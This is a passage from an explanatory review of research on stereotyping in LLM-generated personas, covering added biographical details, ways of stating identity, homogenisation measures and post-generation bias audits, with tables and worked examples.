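where the sum covers all the details the model might invent. The first term on the right is how often the model gives a member of the group that detail, and the second is how often the theme then appears.

Suppose a model makes 70% of the Black women it writes about church choir singers, and focuses mainly on faith in 90% of the texts about singers and 20% of the others. Faith then dominates 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, of the texts. If the prompts instead supply details from real women, 30% of whom sing in a church choir, and the model's two rates stay the same, the figure falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. Supplying the details corrects the excess of choir singers, but it does not correct any tendency to overemphasise faith when the model writes about Black women whose details it has been given.

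A biography that the model invents before answering can help or harm, depending on the kind of writing the prompt calls for, even though it adds no information about the person. If the model were consistent, inventing the details first should not change the result, because it would rely on the same associations either way. Bai and colleagues describe the process in similar terms, as drawing a detailed description from the range of people that the bare facts suggest. But real models are less consistent, and writing a biography brings out different tendencies from answering a survey. In the election study, the biographies were upbeat and the voters drifted left. When Bai and colleagues asked for a novel, the characters had more worries, as characters in novels do, and the personality scores moved closer to real ones.

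This explanation supports adding hobbies, relationships and goals to a prompt when the developer has real details to supply, or at least chooses them independently of the person's race and gender. It gives much less reason to ask a model for "a Black woman with realistic hobbies and goals", because the model would then choose the details using the same associations that produced the stereotypes.

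It also matters whether the details are relevant to the task. One test in the privacy study examined whether people give more truthful information when a website links to its privacy policy. With profiles that described a person's general attitude to privacy, almost all of the 100 simulated people gave false information whether or not there was a link. With profiles written for that situation, all 100 gave false information without the link but only 21 with it, which was much closer to the human result. However, the same kind of tailored profile did badly on questions about attitudes, so relevance does not guarantee good results either.

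### Filling the remaining gaps

No prompt can describe a person completely, so the model will always have something to invent. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured what models add when they are given three facts about a user, typically an occupation and one or two hobbies. For 150 fictional users, twelve models carried out six tasks, including writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday present and describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted more than 143,000 claims into four categories: those that repeated a given fact, followed from one by common sense, relied on a stereotype or had no basis.

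The researchers call the last two categories over-inference. Over-inference made up 44.8% of claims about users who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 37.0% of claims about users who went against one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The rate was higher for users who fitted a stereotype in all twelve models, by 4.0 to 10.5 percentage points.

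This suggests that a hobby is more useful when it breaks a stereotype than when it fits one. However, the two sets of users had different jobs and hobbies, so something else about those details may have caused the difference. For example, powerlifting may give a model more to write about than yoga does. The study also had no version without hobbies, so it can't show how much the hobbies helped.

Over-inference also differs from stereotyping. On average, 31.1% of claims had no basis, but only 10.5% relied on a stereotype, which could be about an occupation or a demographic group. The 10.5% figure is more relevant to persona prompts, because an invented detail such as "a few plants" in a software engineer's flat is harmless in a fictional portrait, though it would be a false claim about a real user.

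Stereotypes were most common where the supplied facts helped least. They made up 19.8% of claims about the user's home, for which an occupation and a hobby give almost no evidence, compared with 4.5% in dating profiles, where people expect to read about hobbies. Sun and colleagues quote a model's guess that a software engineer's flat was modern and functional. A prompt writer who wants a description of someone's home would probably do better to include a fact about the home than another hobby.

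### Hobbies that signal a group

A hobby can act as an identity marker. In *The Personality Trap*, models had to describe a person, including their gender and sexual orientation, using only answers to a personality questionnaire that contained no demographic facts. When the researchers changed the answers to maximise psychoticism, a trait associated with being tough-minded and unconventional, the share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's output rose from 29% to 89%. In GPT-3.5's output, it stayed below 1%.

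Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found a similar effect with everyday interests. They simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some conversations used neutral items, such as watching films, and others used items that research has linked to a group. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity which group it associates with the user.

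After conversations with items stereotypically linked to Asian people, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 predicted an Asian user 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The models rarely revealed these inferences when users asked directly about their own race or gender, but the inferences could still affect their writing. When asked after one such conversation for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

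Stating the person's identity reduced the effect but did not always remove it. When white or non-binary users had interests linked to another group, Gemma's internal activity matched that group more often than the one the users had named. In all three models, interests could override the user's stated gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues give the example of a man who likes designing clothes, whom Gemma took for a woman.

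These experiments were about users, and the conversations mixed hobbies with food, drinks and character traits, so they don't show what one hobby would do in a persona prompt. But they suggest that some details are risky. If a prompt already describes a woman as Black, adding that she sings gospel gives the model a second cue to write about race, even if it is true of her. A hobby linked to a different group could replace one stereotype with another. Neutral hobbies avoid both problems, but using only those would misrepresent the many people who have interests that others associate with their group.

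When the details come from a real person, removing one because it might trigger a stereotype would make the portrait less accurate. If a Black woman sings in a gospel choir, it would make more sense to keep the choir and add other parts of her life, such as her work or her interest in astronomy. No one has yet tested whether models would then give each part a reasonable share of the text.

### Fixation on the added detail

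A model could also shift its excessive focus from race to whatever the prompt writer has added. None of these studies measured fixation on a hobby, but the privacy study has a close parallel. One survey question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When prompts described each person's attitude to privacy in general terms, 461 of 759 simulated people chose the highest answer, and 125 mentioned practical problems such as not owning a shredder. When the profiles were written specifically for the survey, 754 chose the highest answer and only one mentioned a lack of equipment.

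The tailored profiles emphasised protecting one's privacy, and the models applied this to nearly everyone without accounting for what might prevent people from protecting it. In another test from the same study, a model with a tailored profile treated a casual online quiz as suspicious and a professional-looking survey as trustworthy, although real people had disclosed more on the quiz. Given only demographic facts, the same model had reproduced the human pattern fairly well.

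A hobby is less likely to dominate answers to a survey about shredding. In prose, though, models tend to use the details they are given. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 often worked extra details about the crowdworkers' personas into its answers. That is desirable up to a point, since a detail that never affects the text can't make a portrait less stereotyped. A fair test of the remedy would need to measure how much of each text is about the hobby as well as how much is about race, because a check for identity markers alone would record a success even if the model just repeated something else instead.

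## Does the way identity is stated matter more than the amount of detail?

Some researchers have changed how a persona prompt presents identity while keeping the facts nearly constant, for example by writing "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman". If rewording alone reduces stereotypes, developers have an easier remedy than collecting details such as hobbies and goals. It would also suggest that models overemphasize identity partly because of how prompts state it, and not only because of their training.

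### Nine ways to state the same identity

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on simulated people and found that most of the prompts assigned the role directly and named the identity. They then combined each of three ways of assigning a role with each of three ways of signalling identity. They assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about gender and race. They signalled identity with an ordinary label, a structured label ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or a title and surname.

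The interview format only restated the demographic facts as questions and answers. Unlike the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used, it added nothing about the person's life.

The prompts covered 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. Five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, with 100 responses to each prompt (for names, ten responses for each of ten surnames). Lutz and colleagues deleted names and identity terms copied from the prompt, then counted each group's marked words with the method from *Marked Personas*.

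A regression estimated how the count changes when one feature of the prompt changes and the others stay the same. The table compares each alternative with a direct prompt that uses an ordinary label.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | OLMo 32B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | −14.2 | −6.2 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −18.9 |
| Structured label | −6.3 | −2.1 | −4.3 | −2.9 | −5.1 |
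| Interview | −11.6 | −6.1 | −3.7 | −3.5 | −15.3 |
| Third person | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +2.7 |

When the larger Llama writes a self-description as a Hispanic woman, the regression predicts about 31 marked words with the direct, labelled prompt. Using a name lowers the prediction to 17, and using an interview lowers it to 20. Using both would give about five if the reductions added up. But the same calculation for her social media bio gives minus five, which is impossible, so the combined reduction must sometimes be smaller than the sum of the two.

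The structured label has a smaller effect but is the most informative case, because it gives the model the same race and gender as the ordinary label. All five models still produced fewer marked words with it, which suggests that how an identity is presented contributes to stereotyping separately from the identity itself. The ordinary label may make identity seem more important, but it is also possible that a prompt that looks like a form just leads the model to draw on a different kind of writing. Incidental wording is a less likely explanation, because rephrasing every prompt changed the count by less than two words.

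However, the count of marked words rises with the amount of text, because more words pass the significance test. Self-descriptions had between 4 and 16 more marked words than the shorter bios, so a prompt that led to shorter answers could lower the count without improving the portrayal. In the interview format, Gemma often answered as an AI assistant instead of in its assigned role, and for some groups it did so every time. Lutz and colleagues excluded those answers, which left less text to test and may exaggerate the benefit of interviews for Gemma.

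Other measures support the main result. In all five models, names and interviews reduced the share of Black personas described with words like "resilience" and the share of non-White personas described with words like "heritage". These shares come closer to measuring over-centring, since they show how many personas receive the stereotyped treatment. Names also made the texts more varied in every model. Lutz and colleagues got similar results when they compared only texts written for the same surname, so the added variety probably doesn't come just from using ten surnames instead of one label.

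The gaps between groups in marked-word counts also narrowed, with the standard deviation across groups falling by 3.2 to 11.4 with names and by 2.6 to 10.0 with interviews. Part of this narrowing occurs simply because the counts fell. If one group has 30 marked words and another has 20, halving both reduces the gap from ten to five, but the first group still has 50% more than the second. On the other measures, the gaps narrowed fairly consistently only for the two OLMo models.

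### Answers in Spanish, and worse results from larger models

All the prompts were in English and described people living in the United States. When the larger OLMo model had to "think of" a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in a language other than English, compared with 0.2% for all other groups. The figure for Hispanic personas fell to zero with names or with the interview format. But with an ordinary label, the smaller Llama switched language more often in interviews (12.6% of answers) than in response to direct prompts (8.3%).

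Lutz and colleagues connect this to the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, which treats members of a group as outsiders however long they have lived in a country. A rate that drops from 99% to zero when the wording changes can't be a reliable estimate of how Hispanic Americans write, although many do speak Spanish and a bio that mixes Spanish and English may be realistic.

Larger models did not do better. Llama 70B and Gemma 27B produced the most marked words and the least varied texts, while the smallest OLMo model had the best results. On 100 survey questions, those two models' answers were further from real Americans' answers than random answers would have been. In 88% of cases, Llama 70B gave a single option a probability above 99.9%. It often chose the option that most of the group preferred, but real groups are rarely so close to unanimous.

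The interview format brought survey answers slightly closer to people's in four of the five models, but using names made little difference. The results also show that more capable models aren't necessarily less stereotyped. Five models from three developers are too few to establish a general rule about size, and all five are now old.

### Do names work by hiding the identity?

Wang and colleagues had earlier found some benefit from using names, and suggested that names lead a model towards text written by members of the group. A less encouraging explanation is that the model doesn't associate the name with the intended group.

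In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models to infer a user's race. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3% of the time. When the prompt gave only a first name associated with Black Americans, it did so 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. Llama 3.1 8B recognised even fewer of the names, and when the prompt gave no information about race, it nearly always guessed "White".

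A persona named Tyrone might therefore escape a stereotype about Black men because the model is no longer portraying a Black man, which would replace over-centring with omission. The result doesn't carry over exactly to Lutz and colleagues' experiment, because surnames such as Nguyen and Garcia may be much clearer signals. Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that a model can associate a user with a group without saying so when asked. Even so, anyone using names to reduce stereotypes should check whether readers can still tell who the persona is meant to be.

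Names can also convey the wrong identity. The models in Lutz and colleagues' study sometimes took surnames associated with Black Americans to be French, and one portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. The racial categories and most of the surnames came from American data. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out that Black and white parents in the United States choose many of the same names, so a list of distinctively Black names represents only some Black people. A name's associations also vary by country. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany, where Kevin suggests a lower social class.

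The errors are more common for some groups than for others. Gautam and colleagues cite a study in which software that guesses race from names misclassified 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of white, Chinese and Korean people. Software that guesses gender usually has no category for non-binary people, so it misgenders nearly all of them.

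These figures concern real people. An invented persona has no true gender for the software to get wrong, so the model's interpretation of the name is what matters. Misgendering becomes a direct harm when a persona represents a real participant whose gender the researcher has guessed. Lutz and colleagues avoided first names and signalled gender with "Mr.", "Ms." or the gender-neutral "Mx.", but "Mx." is almost a label itself.

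### Do different signals lead to the same conclusion?

A model's responses to one signal of identity, such as a name, may not predict its responses to another signal of the same identity, such as a label or a conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six signals across seven models and ten personas. The models advised or wrote for a user with the stated identity rather than playing that person. The 1,666 questions included whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, and who was at fault in a personal dispute.

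The results for different identity signals were highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but they led to very different conclusions about bias. Weeber and colleagues looked for differences between personas in 24 combinations of a task with gender, race or age. They found significant differences in 20 combinations when the user's own message stated the identity, nine when the signal was real people's past conversations, and only one when the background instructions gave a name.

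These results are compatible because the correlation mostly reflects differences between the questions. Suppose a model recommends a doctor in 5% of its answers about a mild cold, 50% about a persistent cough and 95% about chest pain. Raising the cough figure to 60% for one group would barely change the correlation, but it would create a difference between groups.

Tonneau and colleagues removed most of this effect by measuring how much each signal changed the answers compared with a prompt containing no identity signal. The changes produced by different signals of the same race then had a correlation of only 0.66, while the changes for Black and White users given the same kind of signal had a correlation of 0.98. How a prompt conveyed race therefore affected the answers more than which race it conveyed, although the changes for Black and White users may be similar partly because the same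 kind of text was added to both prompts. In eight of nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race received the more favourable answers.

A less explicit signal is not always safer. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compared stated identities with characteristics that suggest a group. When the question lacked enough information to answer it, all eight open models were more biased with the characteristics than with the stated identity. The closed models were about equally biased with both. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that a gendered writing style affected models' responses more than a gendered name at the end of the message. Hobbies are more like the characteristics in *ImplicitBBQ* than like surnames, so replacing a label with suggestive hobbies could increase bias.

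### A list of facts or a conversation

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared demographic facts in a list with the same facts spread through a conversation. They had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, for each of 1,000 people who had taken it. The models received either a demographic profile, a conversation in which a simulated user asked a chatbot for career or investment advice, or no information about the person. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest.

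The main measure is the homogenisation rate. For every question, the researchers find the median answer of the real people in a demographic group, and these medians together form the group's centre. The rate is the share of people for whom

distance(model's answers, centre) < distance(person's own answers, centre)

If another randomly chosen member of the group replaces the model, the rate is about 50%, because either person is equally likely to be closer to the centre. Zhong and colleagues use this as their human baseline.

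When given a profile, GPT-5.1 placed 80.8% of people closer to their group's centre than their own answers did, compared with 32.4% when given a conversation. The next table also shows accuracy, measured as the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's. The figures for conversations are averages across the two topics.

| Model | Rate, profile | Rate, conversation | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation |
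|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 |
| QwQ 32B | 66.9% | 52.4% | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 |

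Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy in most models by pulling individuals towards a group prototype, and that conversation partly reverses this. To test whether the pull was demographic, they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rates. In five models, the real rates were significantly higher than the shuffled ones for all six demographic attributes.

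The second half of their conclusion is harder to accept, because very wrong answers can also produce a low homogenisation rate, even the rate of zero that a model would get by copying everyone perfectly. Suppose a group's centre is 5 on each of two questions, and a person answers 8 and 5. A model that answers 6 and 6 counts as homogenising that person, although its answers are only 2.2 points away from theirs. A model that answers 2 and 9 does not count as homogenising them, although its answers are 7.2 points away.

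Error appears to be a large part of the explanation, since GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were all less accurate after a conversation than with no information about the person. Qwen2.5 7B is the best case for conversation, because its rate fell and its accuracy rose compared with the profile, but it was still more accurate with no information.

A more basic objection is that GPT-5 played the users, working from their demographic profiles. It invented the questions about courses and pay, so they could not reveal how the real clerk's values differed from those of other people with the same profile. If the model's answers moved away from the group's centre, they could match his individual views only by luck.

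Zhong and colleagues consider whether conversations written by GPT-5 might have a special effect on GPT-5.1. They point out that the rate fell in all seven models, including those from other developers. That makes a special effect less likely to explain the overall pattern, but it doesn't address the broader problem that the conversations lack real individuality.

Results on their other measures were mixed. Compared with profiles, conversations produced less varied answers within a group in six of the seven models (all except GPT-5.1) and a stronger average pull towards the centre in five. But differences between groups shrank in all seven. Five models exaggerated those differences relative to the human data when given profiles, while only two did when given conversations. This is better evidence that a compact list of labels encourages models to overdo identity.

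Even that comparison changes the instruction as well as the format. The instruction with the profile was to give the user a personalised response, while the instruction with the conversation was to adopt the user's perspective.

One check used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots instead of conversations with a simulated user. Three of the four models tested gave answers 11% to 16% further from the group's centre after reading a real conversation than after reading a profile. The increase for Llama 3.1 70B was small and could be due to chance. Real conversations can show how a person differs from their group, but this check measured only the distance from the centre, so it cannot show whether the answers came closer to what those people believed.

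### Separating the format from the amount

Zhong and colleagues also shortened the simulated career conversations for 200 people. This test comes closest to separating the effect of how the facts are presented from the effect of how much detail is given.

| Information given | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 81.3% | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| One turn of conversation | 85.1% | 61.6% | 77.3% |
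| Three turns | 80.5% | 56.8% | 73.7% |
| Five turns | 23.6% | 36.6% | 72.9% |

For GPT-5.1, neither putting the facts into a conversation nor the new instruction that came with it lowered the rate by itself. The rate fell only when the conversation was long. For DeepSeek-V3, it fell with just one turn, and for Qwen2.5 72B it changed little at any length.

The first turn contained 71% of the demographic keywords, so the later turns added mostly other material. The user's side of the conversation grew from an average of 25 words to 172. This is some evidence that, at least for GPT-5.1, the amount of other content matters more than the format. But longer conversations also include more of the chatbot's advice and put more text between the person's age or job and the survey question. There are also no accuracy figures for each length, so the sudden fall between three and five turns could again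 reflect worse answers.

In another small experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the profile together with statements drawn from the person's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. This seems to count against adding goals and values to a demographic prompt, since the details came from real people. However, many members of a group share values like these, and the answers may also have become more accurate. A less common fact about the person might have lowered the rate.

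### A persona as the narrator

A persona prompt can also give the model an identity from which to write about someone else. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) asked six open models to write short texts about people such as a German who is always on time. The models wrote either as a general assistant or as one of 11 personas defined by politics or generation, such as a conservative or a Baby Boomer.

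The experiment relies on a finding from psychology that people tend to describe behaviour that fits a stereotype in abstract terms ("he is punctual") and unexpected behaviour in concrete ones ("he arrived at ten past nine"). Sommerauer and colleagues measured how concrete and specific the words were and counted negations. They also reversed the stereotype (a German who is not always on time) or replaced it with an unrelated trait (such as hating mice).

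Giving the model a political or generational persona made little difference to how concretely it wrote. Average concreteness stayed within 0.2 points of the assistant's on a five-point scale. Personas that belonged to the group they were describing wrote no more concretely than those that didn't, so a simulated Millennial wrote about Millennials no more concretely than a simulated Baby Boomer did. The personas changed the wording and content, but a closer reading of 720 texts still found familiar themes such as resilience to hardship.

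Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the models wrote stereotyped descriptions whichever persona they adopted. The measures only weakly support such a broad claim, because they also hardly distinguished stereotyped traits from unrelated ones. The models may have stereotyped everyone equally, or they may write abstractly about everything. The human comparison texts don't show which is true, since they came from a Reddit discussion in which people described the stereotypes that fit them.

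### What can be compared, and what can't

Comparisons within a single experiment are the most reliable. Lutz and colleagues found that the same race and gender can produce more or less stereotyped prose depending on the wording. Weeber and colleagues reached a compatible result for advice, where stating an identity in the user's message created more differences between groups than giving a name did. The agreement is useful because the tasks differ so much, but it covers only the direction of the effect. The sizes can't be compared because there is no way to convert 14 fewer marked words into a change in medical advice or a 48-point fall in the homogenisation rate.

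The experiments on wording also cannot be ranked against those on detail. Bai and colleagues varied both the instructions and the profiles, but their new instruction was to answer honestly, which did not change how identity was stated. Any ranking would also depend on how much detail a researcher adds, since "more detail" could mean a single hobby or a two-hour interview.

None of these experiments varies the wording of an identity and the amount of individuating detail independently. That would take at least four prompts for each person, using either a label or a name, with and without the same real details. Suppose that race took up 40% of the sentences with a label alone, 25% with a label and details, 15% with a name alone and 14% with a name and details. Details would then seem to help a great deal in a study that used only labels, but hardly at all in one that used only names. Readers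 would also have to check that the named personas still came across as members of the intended group, because the low figures for names might only mean that the model had not linked the names to that group.

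## Does checking outputs reduce stereotypes, or only find them?

Adding details to a prompt or rewording it affects what the model writes. A post-generation audit checks the finished text, and changes it only if someone acts on the result. Experiments show that models can correct many stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions, especially when a separate model does the checking. There is less evidence on prose, and an audit of finished texts can also miss things that affect how a model treats people.

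### What to do after a failed audit

The simplest response to a flagged text is to discard it and run the prompt again, but the new text comes from the same model and prompt, so it may well have the same fault. A developer can instead return the text to the model with the audit's finding, for example that seven of the 12 sentences are about the woman's race, and ask for a revision. The revision may keep the good parts, but it may also keep the stereotyped plot in slightly different words. A human editor can rewrite the plot, but this is impractical when the output covers 10,000 survey respondents.

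All of this assumes that the auditor knows which text is at fault. If 80 of 100 personas sing gospel, nobody can say which of the 80 to change. The developer could discard gospel-singing personas at random until their share matches the share among real people, but that requires data on how many real people sing gospel. It may be easier to change the prompt, for instance by supplying each persona's leisure activities, and then generate and audit the whole batch again.

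A developer can also withhold the batch. Then nobody reads the stereotyped texts, but if only the personas of Black women failed the audit, the remaining personas include no Black women.

### Correcting multiple-choice answers

Several research teams have had models review and revise their own answers to questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). In one of its stories, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart. The question is who was uncomfortable using the phone, and the options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't be determined". The third is correct, because the story doesn't say. A second version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, which makes him the correct answer.

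In an early experiment, reported in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) put 15,556 questions of the first kind to GPT-3.5. In one method, the model first explained which options relied on invalid assumptions, then answered. In the other, it answered, was told to remove bias, and answered again. The bias score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 with the first method and to 0.023 with the second.

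That score is calculated as

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1)

A model scores zero if it always gives the correct answer, "can't be determined", but also if it always names someone and picks the stereotyped person exactly half the time. Changes to individual answers are therefore better evidence than the score. Second attempts changed 19.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 4.5% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by 15 percentage points.

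The effect of checking depends heavily on the checker. In *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) had a checker mark each answer on whether its reasoning was coherent, considered all the relevant information and avoided stereotypes. Any answer without full marks went back for revision, up to three times. The checker was either the model that had written the answer, in the same conversation, or a model in a separate conversation. The table gives some of the results for 2,118 BBQ questions whose stories don't contain the answer.

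| Writer | Checker | Wrong answers caught | Flagged answers that were wrong | Caught answers corrected | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Itself | 18% | 43% | 75% | 45%, 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | A separate GPT-3.5 | 41% | 78% | 57% | 45%, 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | 91% | 94% | 88% | 45%, 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | 79% | 16% | 58% | 78%, 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | A separate GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 40% | 73% | 78%, 94% |
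| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | 30% | 83% | 49% | 78%, 81% |

In one story, a Hindu and a Mormon tour a farm. Asked which of them was looking for an animal to sacrifice, GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu. When it checked this answer in the same conversation, it gave it full marks and credited it with avoiding stereotypes. In a separate conversation, the same model gave the answer no marks. Opening a new conversation is an easy precaution when using a model as an auditor.

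GPT-4o-mini also flagged many correct answers, but this did little damage. Anantaprayoon and colleagues suspect that its comments on those answers improved the reasoning without changing the answer chosen. A needless revision of a biography would be harder to undo, because it would change the text that readers see.

Adding one sentence to the original prompt, telling the model to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, worked about as well as some of this checking. GPT-4o-mini was 91% accurate when it answered directly with that instruction, and 90% accurate when it checked itself without it. GPT-3.5 scored 65% when it answered directly with the instruction, and 62% when it had the instruction and also checked itself. Only a separate checker raised GPT-3.5's score above 65%.

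Both experiments left out the stories that contain the answer. A model could get a perfect score on the rest by always choosing "can't be determined", so the experiments can't show whether a correction makes a model too cautious.

In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of story. In their own method, a model answers a question as two contrasting personas, such as a grandfather and a grandson, and as a neutral member of the public. Each persona then reads all three answers and revises its own, and this step is repeated until each has revised three times. Finally, the model drops the personas, reviews their last answers and gives its own. Each question takes 13 calls to the model, 12 for the three personas over four rounds and one for the final answer.

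| Model and method | Accuracy when the story lacks the answer | Accuracy when the story gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one answer | 60.1% | 90.0% |
| Told to remove bias and answer again | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| Multi-Persona Thinking | 90.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one answer | 91.9% | 86.8% |
| Told to remove bias and answer again | 98.5% | 79.3% |
| Multi-Persona Thinking | 98.6% | 87.1% |
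| GPT-3.5, one answer | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Told to remove bias and answer again | 96.4% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Persona Thinking | 85.1% | 64.9% |

After the instruction to remove bias, all three models were more likely to answer that they couldn't tell, or to give another wrong answer, when the story contained the answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B did worst. Its accuracy on these stories fell from 83.5% to 51.6% when Chen and colleagues told it to reconsider from the perspectives of both groups. An editor who responds to an audit by cutting every mention of race could make a similar mistake.

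Multi-Persona Thinking largely avoided this drawback, but its effects on stereotyping were mixed. When a story lacked the answer, the smaller Llama originally gave stereotyped answers more often than counter-stereotyped ones, by 7.8 percentage points, and the method cut this gap to 2.8 points. When a story gave the answer, the model was originally 7.1 points more accurate if the truth fitted the stereotype, and the method widened this gap to 8.8 points. Both gaps shrank in the larger Llama.

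The personas in this method are bare labels like "Black man" and "White woman", the kind of prompt that leads to over-centring in prose. The method seems to depend on the neutral persona to offset them. Without it, the smaller Llama's average accuracy across both kinds of story fell from 89.0% to 77.8%, and its bias rose.

### Correcting prose

Multiple-choice tests can let a model decline to guess, an option it doesn't have when writing prose. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "He worked as a ...", with "CEO", "homemaker" and "not enough information" among the possible answers. The correct choice was always to decline to guess, and Multi-Persona Thinking raised the smaller Llama's accuracy from 24% to 61%. A model writing a man's life story has to invent a job for him. Over-centring usually comes from inventing the same kind of detail too often,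 even when no single statement is wrong.

Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what a data engineer should focus on. It recommended data modelling, data warehousing and cloud computing for a man, while its list for a woman began with technical skills and soft skills. Either list could pass a check on its own, so asking the model to revise one of them would probably achieve little. Gallegos and colleagues describe automatic detection of stereotyped assumptions in free text as largely an open question.

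Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, checked prose for a more specific fault, unequal use of agentic and communal language, and then revised it. Agentic language presents people as assertive and in charge, while communal language presents them as caring and helpful. Three models wrote biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters for people of various races and genders. In their reviews, ChatGPT and Llama 3 used the least agentic language for Black professors, especially Black women.

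Instructing the models to avoid bias gave unstable results and often increased the bias. Wan and Chang therefore trained a classifier to find communal sentences and had a model rewrite only those sentences to make them more agentic. This reduced the differences between groups more reliably than the instructions did.

It is the closest of these experiments to the proposed audit, because it finds a fault in prose, changes the affected sentences and measures the result. But the same kind of classifier both selects the sentences and measures the result, so some improvement is almost automatic. The experiment also measures variation between groups, which can be reduced by making everybody sound like an executive. Removing every mention of caring from a nurse's biography could lower that variation without representing the nurse any better. A reviser working on over-centring would have the opposite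 difficulty of finding replacements for the sentences about identity. Individuating details in the prompt could provide them.

*InsideOut* (2025) examined interview scripts set in different cultures and found a fault closer to over-centring. For the United States, models wrote the detailed questions an insider would ask. For countries such as China and Pakistan, they wrote from an outsider's view and focused too much on tradition and its conflict with modern life. Adding fairness guidelines written for the task to the prompt reduced this bias, and so did using AI agents to correct it.

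The prompt-based remedy worked here but often failed for Wan and Chang. This may be because a guideline written for one task can describe the specific fault to avoid, whereas a general request to avoid bias does not. If so, an audit is useful even when no texts are filtered, because it identifies the fault to describe in the next prompt.

### How prompting and auditing combine

Regenerating flagged texts can reduce over-centring without eliminating it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 30 of 100 texts over-centre an identity marker. The audit catches 80% of them, which is 24, and misses six. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 70 good texts, which is seven. The developer discards all 31 flagged texts and runs the same prompts again. If 30% of the new texts have the fault, that adds about nine to the six that the audit missed, leaving about 15 faulty texts in the 100.

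In general, if f is the prompt's failure rate, c is the share of faulty texts that the audit catches and w is the share of good texts that it wrongly flags, the share still over-centred is

f(1 − c) + f × [fc + (1 − f)w]

The first part consists of problems the audit missed, and the second consists of problems that recurred. In the next table, the audit is the same and only the prompt changes.

| Over-centred at first, out of 100 | Texts regenerated | Still over-centred | Reduction |
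|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 3.7 | 63% |
| 15 | 20.5 | 6.1 | 60% |
| 30 | 31 | 15.3 | 49% |
| 60 | 52 | 43.2 | 28% |
| 90 | 73 | 83.7 | 7% |

Regeneration works worst with the prompts that most often produce faulty texts, because the replacements are often faulty too. A better prompt that cuts the failure rate from 30% to 15% removes as many faulty texts as the audit does alone, and using both leaves only six. This assumes that the audit still catches the same share of faulty texts. If the better prompt removes the obvious cases and the audit catches only half of the subtler ones, about ten remain.

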